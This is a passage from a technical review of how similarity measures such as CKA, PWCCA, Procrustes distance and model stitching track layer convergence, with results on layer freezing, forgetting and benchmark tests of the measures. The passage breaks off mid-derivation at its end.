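For the wide residual networks, Brock and colleagues also compared FreezeOut with training for fewer epochs. This is a useful control because a method that saves a fifth of the training time should at least do better than stopping a fifth early. They suggested that freezing may work because of skip connections. But Raghu and colleagues had also seen bottom-up convergence in a network without skip connections, so bottom-up convergence alone may not predict whether freezing will work.

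### Freezing when a layer seems to have settled

Later systems monitored the layers during training and froze each one when it seemed to have converged. Many were designed for fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on a large dataset trains briefly on a new task. *AutoFreeze* (2021) fine-tuned a language model on film reviews and compared each layer with its final state five times per epoch. Layers 0 to 4 reached high SVCCA scores within one epoch. Ideally, a system would freeze each layer as soon as its score passed 0.9, but the score can't be computed during training because it requires the finished network. AutoFreeze uses changes in the size of the gradients instead.

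In an experiment in *SmartFRZ*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 for ten epochs and kept the results as references. They then repeated the fine-tuning, comparing each layer with the reference by CKA and freezing it once its score levelled off. With freezing, ResNet-50 reached 81.75 percent accuracy, compared with 81.68 percent without it, and needed 48 percent less computation. VGG11 reached 74.89 percent with freezing and 74.95 percent without it, and needed 44 percent less computation.

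This is fairly direct evidence that a flat CKA curve can identify layers that no longer need training. Unlike using a threshold, looking for a flat curve doesn't count a layer that starts with a high score as converged until its score stops changing. However, the experiment covers only fine-tuning, in which the lower layers have already learned from millions of photographs.

When Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the layers did not settle strictly from the bottom up. Layer 30 settled before layers 10 and 20, which settled before layers 40 and 50. They attribute this to skip connections, which can let a later layer behave like an earlier one. Their system, SmartFRZ, therefore allows layers to freeze in any order. Its small predictor was trained using CKA curves, but its input is the recent history of 1,024 weights sampled from each layer, so it can run without a finished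 network to compare against.

*Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) used CKA to track the tenth layer of a 32-layer residual network during sparse training, which uses only some of the network's weights. It tentatively concluded that layer freezing would also work in sparse training. However, curves for a single layer cannot show the order in which layers converge.

### Plateaus that end

A flat curve is a less reliable sign of convergence when a network trains from scratch. In *Egeria*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and used PWCCA to compare its layers with their final states. The lowest group of layers was stable from about epoch 50 to epoch 90, but moved closer to its final state after each scheduled drop in the learning rate, at epochs 100 and 150. A researcher who stopped measuring at epoch 90 could easily have mistaken the temporary plateau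 for convergence.

Freezing too early was costly. When Wang and colleagues froze groups of layers at epoch 20 or 50 and left them frozen, final accuracy fell by nearly 2 percent. They designed Egeria to avoid this:

1. After the first rapid phase of training, Egeria copies the network at lower numerical precision and uses the copy as a reference. It replaces the copy with a newer one from time to time.
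2. At regular intervals, it runs the same inputs through both networks. For the lowest group of layers that is still training, it compares the two tables of pairwise similarities between inputs, much as CKA does.
3. If the difference stays nearly constant over several checks, it freezes that group and moves up to the next one.
4. If the learning rate falls by a factor of ten, it unfreezes everything and starts again.

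Across seven vision and language models, Egeria reached the usual accuracy in 19 to 43 percent less time. It saved 28 percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 43 percent for a translation transformer. When Wang and colleagues adjusted AutoFreeze to save the same amount of time on ImageNet, its final accuracy was 1.5 percent lower.

Egeria's success doesn't establish that lower layers converge first, since it always freezes lower groups before upper ones. Freezing from the bottom would save more computation even if every layer converged at the same time because, as Li and colleagues explain, a frozen layer in the middle of the network must still pass gradients down to any layers below it that are training. *Rethinking the Potential of Layer Freezing for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) still justifies freezing lower layers in convolutional networks on the grounds that they learn simple features,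 such as edges, early.

Li and colleagues compared several methods for training ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.89 | 780 |
| Fixed bottom-up schedule | 75.45 | 626 |
| AutoFreeze | 74.06 | 682 |
| SmartFRZ | 76.80 | 621 |

The fixed schedule lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, whereas Raghu and colleagues had reported a gain with a similar schedule on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues also found a loss of 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, but that comparison is less convincing because their ordinary training reached only 77.5 percent accuracy, far below the 92.1 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for the smaller ResNet-56. Still, the two losses make it doubtful that bottom-up freezing improves accuracy in general.

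Sometimes the lowest layer keeps learning while the network's performance is flat. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) studied deep networks in which the layers above the first took steps 200 to 3,800 times smaller than the first layer's. The loss stayed level, but a score that tracked feature learning, called alignment, kept rising because the first layer was improving. The researchers then froze and unfroze the deeper layers partway through training. Freezing them made a falling loss go flat, and unfreezing them made a flat loss fall, while alignment rose in both cases. Of the deeper layers, training only the one directly above the first was enough to make the loss fall, but training only the one next to the output was not.

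In these networks, the first layer's new features improved predictions only if a layer just above could adapt to them. The effect of freezing one layer therefore depends on which other layers are still training. A plateau in the loss is also poor evidence that the first layer has converged.

### Resetting layers after a second task

A network that learns one task and then another often becomes much worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) combined CKA with freezing and resetting to investigate which layers cause it. They divided CIFAR-10 into two tasks of five classes each and trained three types of network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on one task after the other. Each task had its own output layer, and the two tasks shared the other layers.

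They tested the layers in four ways:

1. **CKA.** They compared each group of layers before and after the second task. The lower groups had changed little and the higher groups a lot.
2. **Freezing.** They repeated the second task with the lowest groups frozen. Accuracy on that task hardly fell.
3. **Resetting.** After the second task, they returned some groups to their weights from the end of the first task. Resetting the highest groups greatly improved accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of the lowest groups helped much less.
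4. **Resetting and retraining.** They kept the lower groups as they were after the second task, reset the higher ones and retrained those on the first task. Retraining only the last couple of groups nearly restored the original accuracy.

Resetting is the most informative of these tests because nothing trains afterwards, so the remaining layers cannot compensate. The method comes from a 2019 study by Zhang, Bengio and Singer. The old upper layers worked well with the new lower ones, which confirms that the lower layers had stayed compatible with them, as the CKA scores suggested. The freezing result is weaker evidence because it shows only that lower layers trained on some CIFAR-10 classes are good enough for the others, not that they would have stayed the same without freezing.

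In some cases, retraining gave the network higher accuracy on the first task than it had before training on the second. Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that training on the second task had improved some intermediate layers.

They also checked how much information about the first task was left in the network, by training a linear classifier on its internal activations. These are the accuracies on the first task, in percent:

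| Network | Before second task | After second task | Linear classifier after second task | Linear classifier on untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 86.9 | 47.5 | 80.2 | 44.7 |
| ResNet | 77.1 | 59.2 | 75.9 | 42.0 |
| VGG | 79.7 | 58.8 | 79.0 | 54.3 |

Most of the information was still there after the second task, but changes in the upper layers stopped the network from using it. The classifier relied more on earlier layers than it had before that task.

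Some of the change in the upper layers was also avoidable, possibly because those layers were partly adjusting to a random output layer. The output layer for the second task started with random weights, and the network forgot less if that layer trained alone for up to five epochs before the others started training. A large change in an upper layer is not always harmful. In a simplified model, Ramasesh and colleagues constructed a case in which the final layer changed a great deal without any forgetting, because the two tasks used features that did not overlap.

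### Continued training of language models

Lower layers are not always the stable ones. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (May 2026) adapted text encoders to medical writing. Encoders turn a text into a representation for tasks such as classification, and they usually learn by filling in masked words. One group of models kept training this way throughout, while the others switched to predicting the next word and then returned to masked words for a shorter phase. The detour improved performance on medical tasks, most clearly in French.

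To find out which layers were responsible, the researchers compared models with and without the detour. The raw CKA scores pointed to the middle and upper layers, where the models differed greatly. But two models trained *without* the detour, differing only in their seeds, also differed greatly in those layers. The researchers therefore divided one difference by the other:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1-\text{CKA}(\text{detour}_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}{1-\text{CKA}(\text{masked}'_\ell,\ \text{masked}_\ell)}$$

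Here "masked" and "masked′" are the two models that trained only on masked words, and $\ell$ is the layer. A ratio of 1 means the detour changed a layer no more than a different seed would. The ratio was close to 1 in the middle and upper layers but between 5 and 44 in layers 0 to 7. These ratios are so high partly because changing the seed made little difference in the low layers, which makes the denominator small.

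Freezing supported the corrected scores. These are the average results of the 22-layer French model on eight tasks, as F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100):

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Masked words only | 58.9 |
| Detour | 61.6 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen while predicting next words | 59.3 |
| Detour, layers 8–14 frozen while predicting next words | 61.2 |
| Detour, layers 0–7 frozen during the return to masked words | 61.2 |

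Freezing the low layers during the detour removed almost all of the benefit, while most of it remained when the middle layers were frozen. Freezing the low layers in the return phase instead did little harm. The lower layers of a fully trained encoder can therefore still learn something important when the training objective and the text change. A raw CKA comparison without the seed control would have pointed to the wrong layers. However, the freezing experiments covered only one model size and one language, and they did not freeze layers 15 to 21.

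A separate experiment copied layers from the finished detour model into the finished masked-only model. On one classification task, the detour model had scored 7.1 points higher. Copying layers 0 to 7 made the masked-only model slightly worse, while copying layers 8 to 14 closed 35 percent of the gap. This seems to contradict the freezing results, but the two experiments test different things. Freezing shows which layers must be able to change during training, when the others can adapt to them. Copying puts layers into a network that never adapted to them, so even useful layers can make it worse.

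Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, used CKA without freezing, resetting or swapping layers. They trained Pythia models from scratch on web text, and for some models they added code to the data partway through, a step called midtraining. They then fine-tuned all the models on a specific task. According to CKA, the final layer changed less during fine-tuning on code if midtraining had included code. This held across model sizes and was clearer when CKA was computed on code than on web text.

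Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that midtraining gives fine-tuning a better starting point. That is plausible, but they did not freeze the final layer to test whether the smaller change mattered. The fine-tuned models also ended up highly similar under CKA with or without midtraining, so CKA alone would not have shown that their performance differed. For example, the 70-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.50 on Python code with midtraining and 2.66 without it.

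### Stitching checkpoints together

Another way to compare two networks is to join the bottom of one to the top of the other. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed this method from earlier work by Lenc and Vedaldi. It has three steps:

1. Take the first layers of network B and the layers above layer $\ell$ of network A, and freeze them all.
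2. Insert a simple trainable layer between them. In convolutional networks, this layer forms weighted sums of the filters at each position in the image.
3. Train only the inserted layer on the original task, then measure the error of the combined network.

If $r$ is the representation from B, $A_{>\ell}$ is the top part of A and $s$ is the inserted layer, the stitching penalty is

$$\min_s \mathcal{L}(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

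where $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on the task. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that replacing A's lower layers with B's costs 3 points of accuracy. The penalty is negative if B's layers work better than A's own.

Bansal and colleagues applied stitching to checkpoints from different points in training. Lower layers from later checkpoints improved the performance of less trained networks, and the first layers converged fastest. This agrees with the bottom-up order, but it is a different kind of evidence because it depends on how well the upper layers can use a representation. Stitching can also show that the later version of a layer is better, not just different.

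Stitching and CKA can also give different results. Bansal and colleagues trained networks from different seeds and found that stitching them together added at most 3 percentage points of error, even though some of their CKA scores were close to 0. They argue that CKA counts differences that don't matter for the task. Adding 1,000 neurons with random activations to a layer would lower its CKA score with the original layer, but the stitching layer could give the new neurons zero weight. A layer with a low CKA score can therefore already be good enough for the layers above it.

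Stitching has a version of the starting-score problem. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched the bottom of an untrained network to the top of a trained one. The penalty was high, especially when they replaced many layers. A low penalty is therefore weaker evidence of learning in the first layer or two than in higher layers.

The inserted layer may also do more than align two similar representations. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined layers from different depths of small residual networks. The combined networks could reach high accuracy even when the layers were far apart, as long as the layer supplying the activations came from later in its network than the layer it replaced. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the inserted layer produced activations that differed from those the upper layers normally receive but led to similar answers. If so,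 an early checkpoint could pass the stitching test while its layers were still far from their final representations.

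## Controlled tests of whether the measures detect changes that matter

In 2021, Ding and colleagues set out two requirements for a similarity measure, borrowing their terms from statistical testing. The measure should have sensitivity, responding to changes that affect what a network can do, and specificity, ignoring changes that don't. A measure that lacks sensitivity can score a layer close to 1 while it is still learning something the network needs, and one that lacks specificity can make a finished layer look unfinished because of harmless drift.

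Testing whether CCA and CKA detect changes that matter requires pairs of representations whose differences are known to matter or known not to. Researchers rarely know this about two ordinary checkpoints, so they have mostly used pairs constructed for the test, such as networks that differ only in their random seeds.

### Finding the same layer in another network

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. They excluded the output layer, which left nine candidates, so random guessing would have been right about 11 percent of the time.

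| Measure | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| SVCCA (mean squared correlation) | 15.1 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| SVCCA (mean correlation) | 9.9 |
| Mean CCA | 1.4 |

PWCCA did no better than guessing, and mean CCA did much worse, probably because wide layers get high CCA scores with almost anything, so the same few layers kept coming out as the best match. Kornblith and colleagues tried other thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the network's structure.

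The results were very different for ten translation transformers, whose twelve sublayers all had the same width. Every measure did far better than chance. Kornblith and colleagues took activations from four places in each sublayer, and PWCCA beat linear CKA at three of them. For example, on the direct output of the attention and feed-forward operations, PWCCA was right 96.1 percent of the time and CKA 86.0 percent. In the 2025 tests on GPT-2 described earlier, CKA did better than SVCCA, but by much less than in the convolutional networks. CKA's large advantage therefore seems specific to networks with wide layers of unequal size.

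Kornblith and colleagues also compared CKA with a direct test of what the layers contributed. They made a convolutional network eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy from 94.1 to 91.9 percent. CKA showed that more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. Linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway up the network, so in this case a high CKA score correctly identified layers that added nothing.

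Matching layers across seeds is a different task from following one training run. To match layers, a measure has to ignore differences between seeds, but all checkpoints of a run share one seed. CKA succeeds at matching partly because of strong directions shared between seeds, so its success does not show that it would detect changes in weaker directions within a run. PWCCA fails to match layers in convolutional networks, but it might still be able to follow one of those layers through training.

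### Changing the seed or the depth

Ding and colleagues compared the effects of random seed and layer depth in BERT, a text encoder with twelve layers of 768 neurons each. For five pairs of models trained from different seeds, they measured the distance from each layer of one model to every layer of both models.

Under PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own model, so changing the seed affected the distance more than even large changes in depth did. CKA did better: the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or 10 of the same model. The Procrustes distance could distinguish layers in this way only if they were four or five layers apart.

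Ding and colleagues suggest that the seed mainly affects the weaker components of a representation, which layers of the same network tend to share. CCA gives these components too much weight. This could also affect convergence curves, because a checkpoint and the finished network come from the same random initialization. Part of a high PWCCA score between them may reflect weaker components that training never altered.

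### Deleting principal components

To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted the principal components of a BERT layer one by one, starting with the smallest. Along the way, they trained probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components. They also measured how far the reduced representation was from the original. A measure counted as detecting the change once this distance exceeded the average distance between models with different seeds.

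In the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 80 percent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50 percent. These were the results:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA detected the change only when about 23 of the 768 directions were left. By then, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. A layer that has formed only its few strongest directions could therefore have a high CKA similarity to its final state while still missing much of the information it will later carry.

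The test slightly exaggerates the problem for convergence curves, because training usually replaces weak directions instead of deleting them, and replacement lowers CKA further. If deleting some directions gives a CKA score of 0.9, replacing them with uncorrelated directions of the same variance gives 0.81.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, use linear readouts, which are weighted sums of a layer's neurons, to explain what CKA can miss. Suppose we choose a random target value for each input and fit a linear readout from each of two representations to those targets, with a penalty on large weights. They proved that the agreement between the two readouts, averaged over random targets and suitably normalised, equals linear CKA. Penalising large outputs instead of large weights gives the mean squared canonical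 correlation.

Two layers can have similar readouts on average even if one layer fails completely on a particular task. In the earlier four-input example, the early checkpoint and late A had a CKA score of 0.99. A readout from the early checkpoint can group the cat with the truck, but a readout from late A can't, because the layer has lost that pattern. If the network needed this grouping, the CKA score would be badly misleading. Harvey and colleagues also showed that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse doesn't hold.

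### Comparing scores with differences in function

The tests so far assume that a change of seed is unimportant. Ding and colleagues found that this is not always true, so they designed a benchmark that measures differences in function directly:

1. Collect representations that vary in some respect, such as seed or depth.
2. Choose one ability to measure, such as a probe's accuracy, and take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
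3. For every other representation, calculate its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means that the measure puts the representations in the same order as the differences in accuracy, and 0 means there is no relation.

These are some of the results from 2021:

| What varied | Ability measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
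|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components of BERT | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed of BERT | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds of BERT | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
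| Seed of an image classifier | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

(Ding and colleagues could not compute PWCCA for the image classifiers because the layers had more neurons than there were inputs.)

CKA was best at tracking differences in depth, and PWCCA was best at tracking deleted components. The Procrustes distance performed nearly as well as the best measure on both.

The results on misleading sentence pairs qualify the earlier conclusion about PWCCA, because some of its response to the seed reflected real differences in behaviour. The 100 models in that test differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. PWCCA tracked these differences in accuracy better than CKA did, even though both measures used activations on ordinary sentences.

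None of the measures was much use in the last three rows of the table, so the way a network handles unusual inputs may still be changing after its convergence curve has levelled off.

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a later comparison in which CKA and the Procrustes distance both tracked network function better than the CCA measures. Of the measures common in this literature, the Procrustes distance has performed most consistently in these tests, but few convergence studies have used it.

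### Changing CKA while keeping accuracy

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for cases in which CKA is misleading. They first compared three networks: one trained on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, one that had memorised random labels, and one that was untrained. In the early layers, the correctly trained network had high CKA scores with both of the others. But the filters in those layers looked very different, and probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

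A high CKA score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has learned anything, as Sharon and Dar's results for the first layer of ResNet-18 also suggest.

Davari and colleagues also produced low CKA scores for representations that were equally useful. They took a trained network's activations on 10,000 images from the last layer before the output and found the linear classifier that best separated the classes. They then shifted the activations for all the images of one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. The classifier still sorted more than 90 percent of the images correctly, but CKA between the original and shifted activations fell quickly to almost 0. Shifting the activations for a single image could also make the score drop sharply, although the shift had to be much larger. The paper includes a theorem that explains this sensitivity.

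In a third experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network to produce chosen CKA scores. They started with a classifier that was 85.9 percent accurate and set a target score for each pair of its layers. They then trained it further to move the scores towards the targets while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Accuracy was 85.5 percent when they made all the layers as similar as possible, and 85.4 percent when they made them as different as possible. They also made the heat map of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin, and accuracy never fell below 85.3 percent.

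The researchers had not specified how the network should reach its targets. When they plotted the last hidden layer of the network with highly similar layers, they saw that part of one class had moved far away from everything else, the same kind of shift they had earlier made by hand.

*Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (November 2026) describes training a model on neural recordings from different subjects, with CKA as part of the training objective. Training raised CKA within each batch. But giving CKA thirty times more weight did not improve agreement on held-out data, and it left classification accuracy almost unchanged, at 0.236 compared with 0.248.

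These experiments show that CKA and performance don't always change together, but not how often this happens in ordinary training, which doesn't optimize for a CKA target. Davari and colleagues say that some of the changes they studied may not occur in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together. A sensible check on a convergence curve is to plot the activations and recalculate the score without any small group of inputs that lies far from the rest. If the curve changes shape, it mostly reflected those inputs.

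### When a layer and its function change separately

A better measure would not solve all of these problems. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved in *Not all solutions are created equal* that the hidden representation and function of a two-layer linear network can change independently. Many different pairs of weight matrices give exactly the same output in these networks, and moving gradually from one pair to another can change the hidden layer almost arbitrarily without affecting the output.

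They showed something similar in a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until a plot of the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

Changes to the weights above a layer can change what the network does while the layer itself stays the same. No measure that examines only that layer can detect this, so finding that a layer has stopped changing doesn't show that the network has finished learning to use it.

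Real networks probably have less freedom than the proof allows. Braun and colleagues showed that the training data completely determine the table of input similarities that CKA compares if the network's weights are as small as possible, or if the network is as robust as possible to random noise in its weights. Common training methods tend to favour small weights, which may be why separately trained networks often resemble each other.

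*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) plotted the main principal components of models learning geometric tasks, such as estimating distances and angles. The plots barely changed after about the first 15 percent of training, but accuracy kept rising. Later layers may have been learning to use the representation, or the improvement may have come from directions with too little variance to appear in the plots.

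*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) followed residual networks through a sequence of tasks. In the upper three of four stages, CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 more tasks. The activations for individual inputs had changed much more, so the layers had largely preserved the similarities between inputs while changing how they encoded each one.

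The lowest stage was the least stable, with a CKA score of only about 0.64 between neighbouring checkpoints. In contrast, Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2020 that the lower layers changed least when they trained networks on two tasks in succession. Lower layers are therefore not always the most stable when the task keeps changing.

### A benchmark of 24 measures

The broadest comparison so far is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*. They tested 24 measures on 14 network architectures for language, images and graphs (data made up of linked items). Their six tests fall into three groups:

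- **Predictions.** Among models that differ only in their seeds, does a lower similarity score go with a larger difference in accuracy, or in individual predictions?
- **Training conditions.** Can the measure separate groups of models trained with different proportions of random labels, with different misleading shortcuts in the data, or with different amounts of artificial variation in the inputs?
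- **Layer order.** Within one network, do layers that are further apart get lower scores?

No measure was best for every type of data. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The Procrustes distance was always in the top half, while the CCA measures generally did worse. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which compares the nearest neighbours of each input and had received little attention in earlier comparisons.

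The results also varied between tests. This table gives scores for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet-18 on photographs, with 1 as the best possible score in each test:

| Test | Network | PWCCA | SVCCA | Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in predictions | BERT | −0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Differences in predictions | ResNet-18 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | BERT | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
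| Random labels | ResNet-18 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Layer order | BERT | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Layer order | ResNet-18 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.87 |

The layer-order test is the closest to a convergence study, because it compares an ordered series of representations within one network. CKA did well on both BERT and ResNet-18. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but was almost useless for ResNet-18, which is a reason for some caution about the PWCCA curves that Wang and colleagues drew for a similar network, ResNet-56, while designing their layer-freezing system.

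Even the best of these four measures was only moderately related to differences in predictions, so a small change in a layer's score is a poor guide to how much the network's predictions have changed.

*ReSi* does not directly test whether a measure can tell when a lower layer has finished learning. Apart from the layer-order test, it uses only the last hidden layer, and all its models had finished training. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that others could extend it to other layers. A version for studying convergence would also need checkpoints where the effect of training each layer further was already known, perhaps from freezing experiments.

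### Language models that agree most when they are wrong

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (May 2026) tested whether language models are most alike on the problems they solve, as they should be if similar representations meant similar reasoning. They gave 14 models 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and used CKA to compare the models' activations at the end of each question.

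The average similarity score between models was 0.897 on questions that at most four models answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least ten answered correctly. The models were more alike on the questions they tended to get wrong. The same was true of two larger models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters.

The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense and reversed for mathematics, where the score was 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it independently.

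The models were also more similar in their earlier layers. Usama and Chang trained probes to predict from a layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly, and split each model at the first layer where the probe did better than chance. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models seem to have encoded the questions similarly but produced their answers differently.

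Usama and Chang then tested whether the models used the information the probes had found. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5 percent of answers in one test and 5.5 percent in another. However, the evidence that the models shared this information was already weak. A probe trained on one model and applied to another was right 66 percent of the time, but always choosing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent.

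CKA sometimes tracks behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) measured the similarity of two language models with four variants of CKA and found consistent relationships between that similarity and how the models behaved when they interacted. Usama and Chang's results show that such a relationship may not hold on a new task, or even on a different set of questions.

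The average CKA score between randomly initialised models was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Architecture and input alone can therefore produce a high score, and training can lower it. This matters for convergence curves because two checkpoints of one model share the same architecture and input, which could raise their scores.

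## How outliers, dominant directions and small samples distort the scores

In the controlled tests, CKA sometimes stayed high while a layer lost useful information and sometimes fell sharply after a harmless change. Both errors result from how CKA is calculated, so a researcher can predict when they are likely and check a convergence curve for them.

### Why the strongest directions dominate CKA

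Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out how much a single principal component contributes to a similarity score. They took a representation $X$, replaced its $k$th component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the altered version $\tilde X_k$ with the original. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of component $i$, the scores are approximately

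$$\text{CKA}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{NBS}(X,\tilde X_k)\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

Normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine similarity that corresponds to the orthogonal Procrustes distance. Replacing a component lowers NBS in proportion to the component's variance and lowers CKA in proportion to the square of that variance.

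The difference is large when one component is much stronger than the rest. Suppose one component carries half of a layer's variance and 50 others carry 1 percent each. The squared shares are 0.25 for the strong component and 0.0001 for each weak one, so the strong component accounts for 98 percent of the CKA score:

| Replaced with noise | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|
| One weak component | 0.9996 | 0.99 |
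| All 50 weak components | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| The strong component | 0.02 | 0.50 |

In such a layer, 50 of the 51 directions could still be far from their final state when the CKA curve reached 0.98.

Cloos and colleagues checked the two formulas on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains, and the measured scores matched the formulas well. They also started with random numbers and adjusted them step by step to raise their similarity to a recording. When similarity was measured with CKA, the adjusted data captured the recording's weaker components only at very high scores. For one recording, even a CKA score near 1 did not guarantee that a classifier could tell from the adjusted data whether the monkey was attending to colour or to motion.

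The components appeared at almost the same scores when Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random data that had the same variances. The order in which the components appeared therefore came from the variances and the measure, and perhaps the method of adjustment, not from what the neurons encoded. Cloos and colleagues also found no fixed score that marks a good match. On an angle-based version of the Procrustes score, 0.5 was enough for one recording, but a good match for another required more than 0.8. This is a reason to distrust fixed thresholds for convergence, such as the CKA score of 0.45 in the Pythia study by Diehl Martinez and colleagues.

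Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, ran the opposite test to the deletions in BERT, which had started with the weakest components. Raju built synthetic data whose singular values were 100, 50, 33 and so on, so that the variance of component $i$ was proportional to $1/i^2$, and then deleted the strongest component. CKA with the original fell from 1 to 0.273. The result is easy to check by hand, because deleting a component leaves a CKA score equal to the square root of the remaining share of squared variance:

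$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\ge2} i^{-4}}{\sum_{i\ge1} i^{-4}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.082}{1.082}}\approx0.28$$

The deleted component carried about 61 percent of the variance but 92 percent of the squared variance. Raju's Procrustes score fell to 0.389, almost exactly the share of variance remaining. That score appears to be the square of NBS, which would be about 0.63. Debiased CKA fell to 0.262, so correcting for small samples does not solve this problem.

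To check a convergence curve for this fault, a researcher can calculate the first principal component's share of the squared variance at each checkpoint. If the share is above about 0.9, the curve mostly reflects that component. The next step is to remove the component from both representations and recompute the curve. It also helps to use a method from Cloos and colleagues, which predicts each principal component of the finished layer from the checkpoint's activations by linear regression. Plotting how well each component is predicted over training shows which directions have settled, provided there are many more inputs than neurons.

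### How a single input can change the score

CKA can also depend heavily on a few inputs. The theorem behind the experiments of Davari and colleagues concerns a representation $X$ in which some inputs, the subset $S$, stay where they are. All the other inputs shift by a distance $c$ in the same direction $v$. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the shifted version approaches

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\text{CKA}(X,X_{S,v,c})=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\big\|\operatorname{mean}_{x\in S}\,x\big\|^2}{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{d}$$

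The right-hand side has three factors:

- $\rho$ is the share of inputs that did not move.
- The middle fraction takes the average activation of those inputs and divides its squared length by the average squared length over all inputs.
- $d=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$ is the participation ratio, which measures how many directions share the variance. It is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and 1 if a single direction has all of it.

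The direction $v$ does not appear in the limit, so the result is the same whichever way the inputs shift.

Suppose $S$ contains a single outlier, one of 10,000 inputs. CKA centres the data, so moving the other 9,999 inputs one way is equivalent to moving this one the opposite way. The first factor is then $1/9{,}999$. If the input originally had an activation of typical length, the middle factor is 1, and if the participation ratio is 25, the last factor is 5. The limit is therefore $5/9{,}999$, or about 0.0005, so CKA falls almost to zero even though the other 9,999 inputs keep exactly the same distances from one another.

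The theorem gives the limit but not how far the outlier has to move. That is easy to work out if the variance is spread evenly over $d$ directions and the shift is in a direction the layer does not otherwise use. If $m$ of the $n$ inputs shift together, $m$ is much smaller than $n$, and $c$ is measured in typical activation lengths, then

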